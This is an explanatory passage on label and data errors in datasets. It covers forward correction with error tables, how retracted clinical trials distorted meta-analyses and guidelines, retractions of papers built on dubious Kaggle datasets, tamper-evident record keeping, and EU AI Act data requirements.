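Dropping a whole source also removes the people or places that only that source covered. For example, a dataset might have 9,000 hospital patients, 10% of whom have a disease, and 1,000 patients from its only rural clinic, 40% of whom have it. Without the clinic, the share with the disease falls from 13% to 10%, and the training data has no rural patients. If the builder drops the clinic from the test data as well, the test score can't show how badly the model does on such patients. The builder should therefore name the missing group in the documentation.

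### Training with an error table

If a source makes honest mistakes at a known rate, a builder can keep its labels and put the mistakes into the training calculation. Suppose a clinic records 20% of true positives as negative and never invents a case. Researchers call the method forward correction, and for this clinic it works as follows:

1. The model predicts that a patient has a 0.9 chance of having the disease.
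2. The training program applies the clinic's error table. The chance that the clinic recorded the disease is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the chance that it recorded none is 0.28.
3. The program compares the recorded label with 0.72 instead of 0.9. If the record is negative, the cross-entropy loss is −log(0.28), or 1.27. Without the table it would be −log(0.1), or 2.30.
4. After training, users ignore the table and take the model's own prediction, 0.9, as the answer.

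The model therefore loses less for contradicting a negative record from a clinic that often misses cases. Records from a more careful clinic can go through a different table in the same training run. With more than two classes, the predicted chance of recorded label *j* is

*qⱼ* = Σᵢ *pᵢTᵢⱼ*

where *pᵢ* is the model's probability for true class *i* and *Tᵢⱼ* is the share of that class that the source records as *j*. If the table is right, the model that minimises this loss over unlimited data is also the best model for the true labels.

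With limited data, even a perfect error table may not be enough. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, gave networks the exact table for photograph collections with planted errors. Accuracy rose, then fell during long training until it was no better than without the table, because the networks memorised the labels. For a single negative record from the clinic above, the loss is −log(1 − 0.8*p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0. For a positive record, it is smallest at *p* = 1. A network flexible enough to fit every record therefore ends up reproducing them all, including the missed cases.

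Feng and colleagues deliberately left out the usual aids to training, so the collapse is probably milder in practice. *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (2026) notes that early stopping and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) help. A developer needs some labels known to be correct to decide when to stop training.

The table is hard to get right. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) warns that accurate estimates may not be feasible in real applications. If an audit of 100 patients with the disease finds that the clinic missed 20, the true share of missed cases could be from about 13% to 29%. Larger errors in the table distort the model's predictions more. If the clinic misses 40% of cases rather than 20%, only 54% of patients with a 0.9 chance of having the disease will have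 a positive record. A model trained with the 20% table will learn to give them a chance of 0.54/0.8, or about 0.68.

An alternative to an audit is to estimate the table with a model. In *FedEFC* (2025), several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and each builds its own table by comparing its recorded labels with the model's confident predictions. Separate tables allow for differences between sources, but they will understate any systematic fault that the model has learned.

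A dishonest source won't yield a usable error table. If an official changes pollution readings only when they fall just above a limit, the error rate depends on the true reading, and the official may stop while auditors are watching. The problem is more basic when a clinic invents patients, because an error table starts from the true class and an invented patient doesn't have one.

### Retracted trials in later analyses

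Repairing a dataset does not correct the results that people have already based on it. Medicine has the best evidence of how far such errors spread, because journals publish retractions and reviewers list the trials they use. A systematic review collects all the studies on a question and often includes meta-analyses, which combine their results into one estimate.

In the VITALITY study, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, looked for later uses of 1,330 retracted clinical trials. They found 312 of the trials in 4,095 meta-analyses from 847 reviews. (Mo and colleagues wrongly describe all 1,330 as contaminating these analyses.) The researchers could reproduce 3,902 of the meta-analyses exactly, so they recalculated those without the retracted trials:

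| What changed | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |

In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial, so dropping them left no evidence. Removing retracted trials also changed the result of a 2006 review of drugs against nausea after surgery, led by John Carlisle, who later audited the trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*. Across 19 trials, patients given droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick than those given granisetron. Without the retracted trials, only three remained, and they showed no clear difference.

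The 16.0% figure needs care, because removing a sound trial can also change significance. Suppose six trials of equal size have a combined p-value of 0.036. If one is removed and the other five show the same average effect, the p-value rises to 0.055, above the usual limit of 0.05. In the typical meta-analysis here, one trial in six had been retracted.

Xu and colleagues compare trials retracted for data problems with those retracted for other reasons, which might help to separate the two effects. But the percentages and intervals they give for the second group are identical to those for all meta-analyses of treatment benefits, a much larger group. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison is best ignored until someone checks it.

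Few reviewers corrected their work after a retraction. Mo and colleagues cite a figure of 5% of reviews. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, describes a separate analysis of 61 reviews in leading medical journals, of which 11 had been corrected or retracted. That rate may be higher because leading journals are more careful. Some reviewers also failed to check for retractions before publishing, since 38% of the reviews in VITALITY appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted.

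The errors carried over into medical guidelines. Xu and colleagues identified 157 guideline documents that used evidence from the 68 most seriously affected reviews. These documents did not necessarily give bad advice. A 2014 guideline, for instance, used the nausea review but not its comparison of droperidol with granisetron.

Checking trials before using their data avoids much of this problem. Mo and colleagues describe a review of ivermectin for COVID-19 in which the reviewers first checked each trial's registration, ethics approval and plausibility. They excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials, which materially changed the conclusions, and found no clear reduction in deaths. Some of the excluded trials may have been honest but badly documented, so such screening can introduce its own bias.

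### Retractions and removals after the Kaggle study

Journals have started to retract papers built on the two Kaggle tables of stroke and diabetes patients. By July 2026, according to QUT, they had retracted seven of the 125 that Gibson and colleagues had found. Retraction Watch quotes recent notices saying that the "provenance and validity" of the data "cannot be confirmed". Editors can retract a paper on these grounds without proving that anyone invented the patients, which is much quicker than a fraud investigation.

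The stroke table is still online. In early July, a new preprint justified using it because it was "widely adopted", and cited a count of more than 100 articles, taken from the study that criticised the table.

Kaggle did remove a separate collection of images that supposedly showed stroke patients, but it did so after a copyright complaint, not because the data was bad. Adrian Barnett had told the company that the collection was "scientific nonsense", but it stayed up. He then matched four of its photographs to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. The journal complained, and the collection was gone by July. Its page now shows only an error message, so researchers who downloaded the images earlier can't learn from it that anything was wrong.

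Removing a dataset wouldn't eliminate every copy, even if the host explained the removal. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* describes a collection of more than 2,900 photographs of children, half of them labelled autistic, that a retired engineer took from websites without confirming any diagnosis. Kaggle removed the collection in 2022, but the engineer put it on Google Drive, and other users posted what appeared to be copies on Kaggle.

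After complaints about two papers, the publisher Springer Nature searched everything it had published for uses of the photographs and decided to retract 38 works. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications, from several publishers, that cited some version of the collection. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* reports that the publisher IEEE has since attached warnings to 25 articles, and that several papers elsewhere have not been retracted.

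### Keeping a list of every use

Springer Nature had to search for these papers because nobody had kept a list. Anyone who maintains a dataset should record every model trained on it, every model trained on those models' outputs, and every score calculated from it, along with the dataset version used. If a clinic's labels turn out to be false, the maintainer can then find the affected models and the published scores that need recalculating. Deleting the clinic's rows doesn't change a model that has already learned from them, so developers may have to retrain it.

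A hash identifies a file more reliably than a version number, which is easy to forget or reuse. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents, and changing a single label changes the code. Two teams can compare hashes to find out whether they used the same file. But saving the same table in another format also changes the hash, so finding altered copies requires comparing the rows.

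### Preventing the next fault

The most useful entry in a calibration log is the error the technician found before adjusting the instrument. If the technician writes only "calibrated", nobody can correct the readings from the months before. The recorded errors also help to set the interval between checks. If a thermometer drifts by 0.1 °C a month and an error of up to 0.5 °C is acceptable, someone should check it at least every five months.

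A second sensor gives warning between calibrations if it can fail independently of the first. At Charles de Gaulle, another thermometer in the same shelter would probably have warmed up too, while one across the airfield would not. Physical protection, such as a higher fence, a camera and a seal on the shelter, makes tampering harder and can provide evidence of it.

Each entry in a written record should carry a signature and the time it was made, taken from a clock that the recorder can't change. These times can expose invented entries. If a nurse enters breathing rates for 12 patients in four minutes, the nurse can't have counted every patient's breaths for a full minute. An instrument can also sign its readings, by using a secret key to calculate a code that others can check. The signature shows which key signed the reading and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the reading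 is true. If someone heats a thermometer, it will still produce a valid signature for the false temperature.

Corrections should leave the old value visible, with the name of the person who changed it, the time and the reason. The US Weather Bureau's ban on erasures didn't stop anyone from copying out a clean sheet, and a database administrator may similarly be able to rewrite an edit history. One defence is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. The administrator could still rebuild the chain, so somebody outside the organisation should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash.

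All of these measures work better when the recorder has nothing to gain from a particular value. A city that wants to report blue-sky days shouldn't run its own pollution monitors, and an annotator shouldn't earn more for finishing faster. If the recorder's stake can't be removed, other safeguards can make the value harder to manipulate, for example taking the median of several instruments. If a bet depended on the median high from five stations reading 18.1, 18.4, 18.5, 18.6 and 18.8 °C, heating the last sensor until it read 21.9 °C would leave the median at 18.5 °C.

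### Legal duties

Drug regulators already require many of these measures. In the United States, the electronic records rule, 21 CFR Part 11, requires a time-stamped history of who created, changed or deleted an entry, and a change must not hide the earlier value. Under the FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity in drug manufacturing, records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous (made at the time of the work), original or a true copy, and accurate (ALCOA). These rules cover records that drug regulators require, not a table uploaded to Kaggle, but dataset builders can adopt the same standard.

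Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the training and test data of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. Developers must document the data's origin, check it for biases and gaps, and manage how they collect, label and clean it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for its purpose (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). According to an explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, these requirements also cover the labels.

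The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits "to the best extent possible", which makes the duty sound stricter than it is. The law doesn't set a maximum label error rate. A developer with a documented audit would be in a much better position than one who could only say that the data was popular.

Article 10 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites delays in preparing the technical standards developers need. According to the law firm VdA, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products or used as their safety components.

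The amendment also moved a provision relevant to faults like the pulse oximeter's into a new Article 4a. To find out whether labels are wrong more often for Black patients, a developer needs to know which patients are Black, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. Article 4a allows it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data won't do. The developer must delete the sensitive data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so any audit by patient group has to be finished before then.
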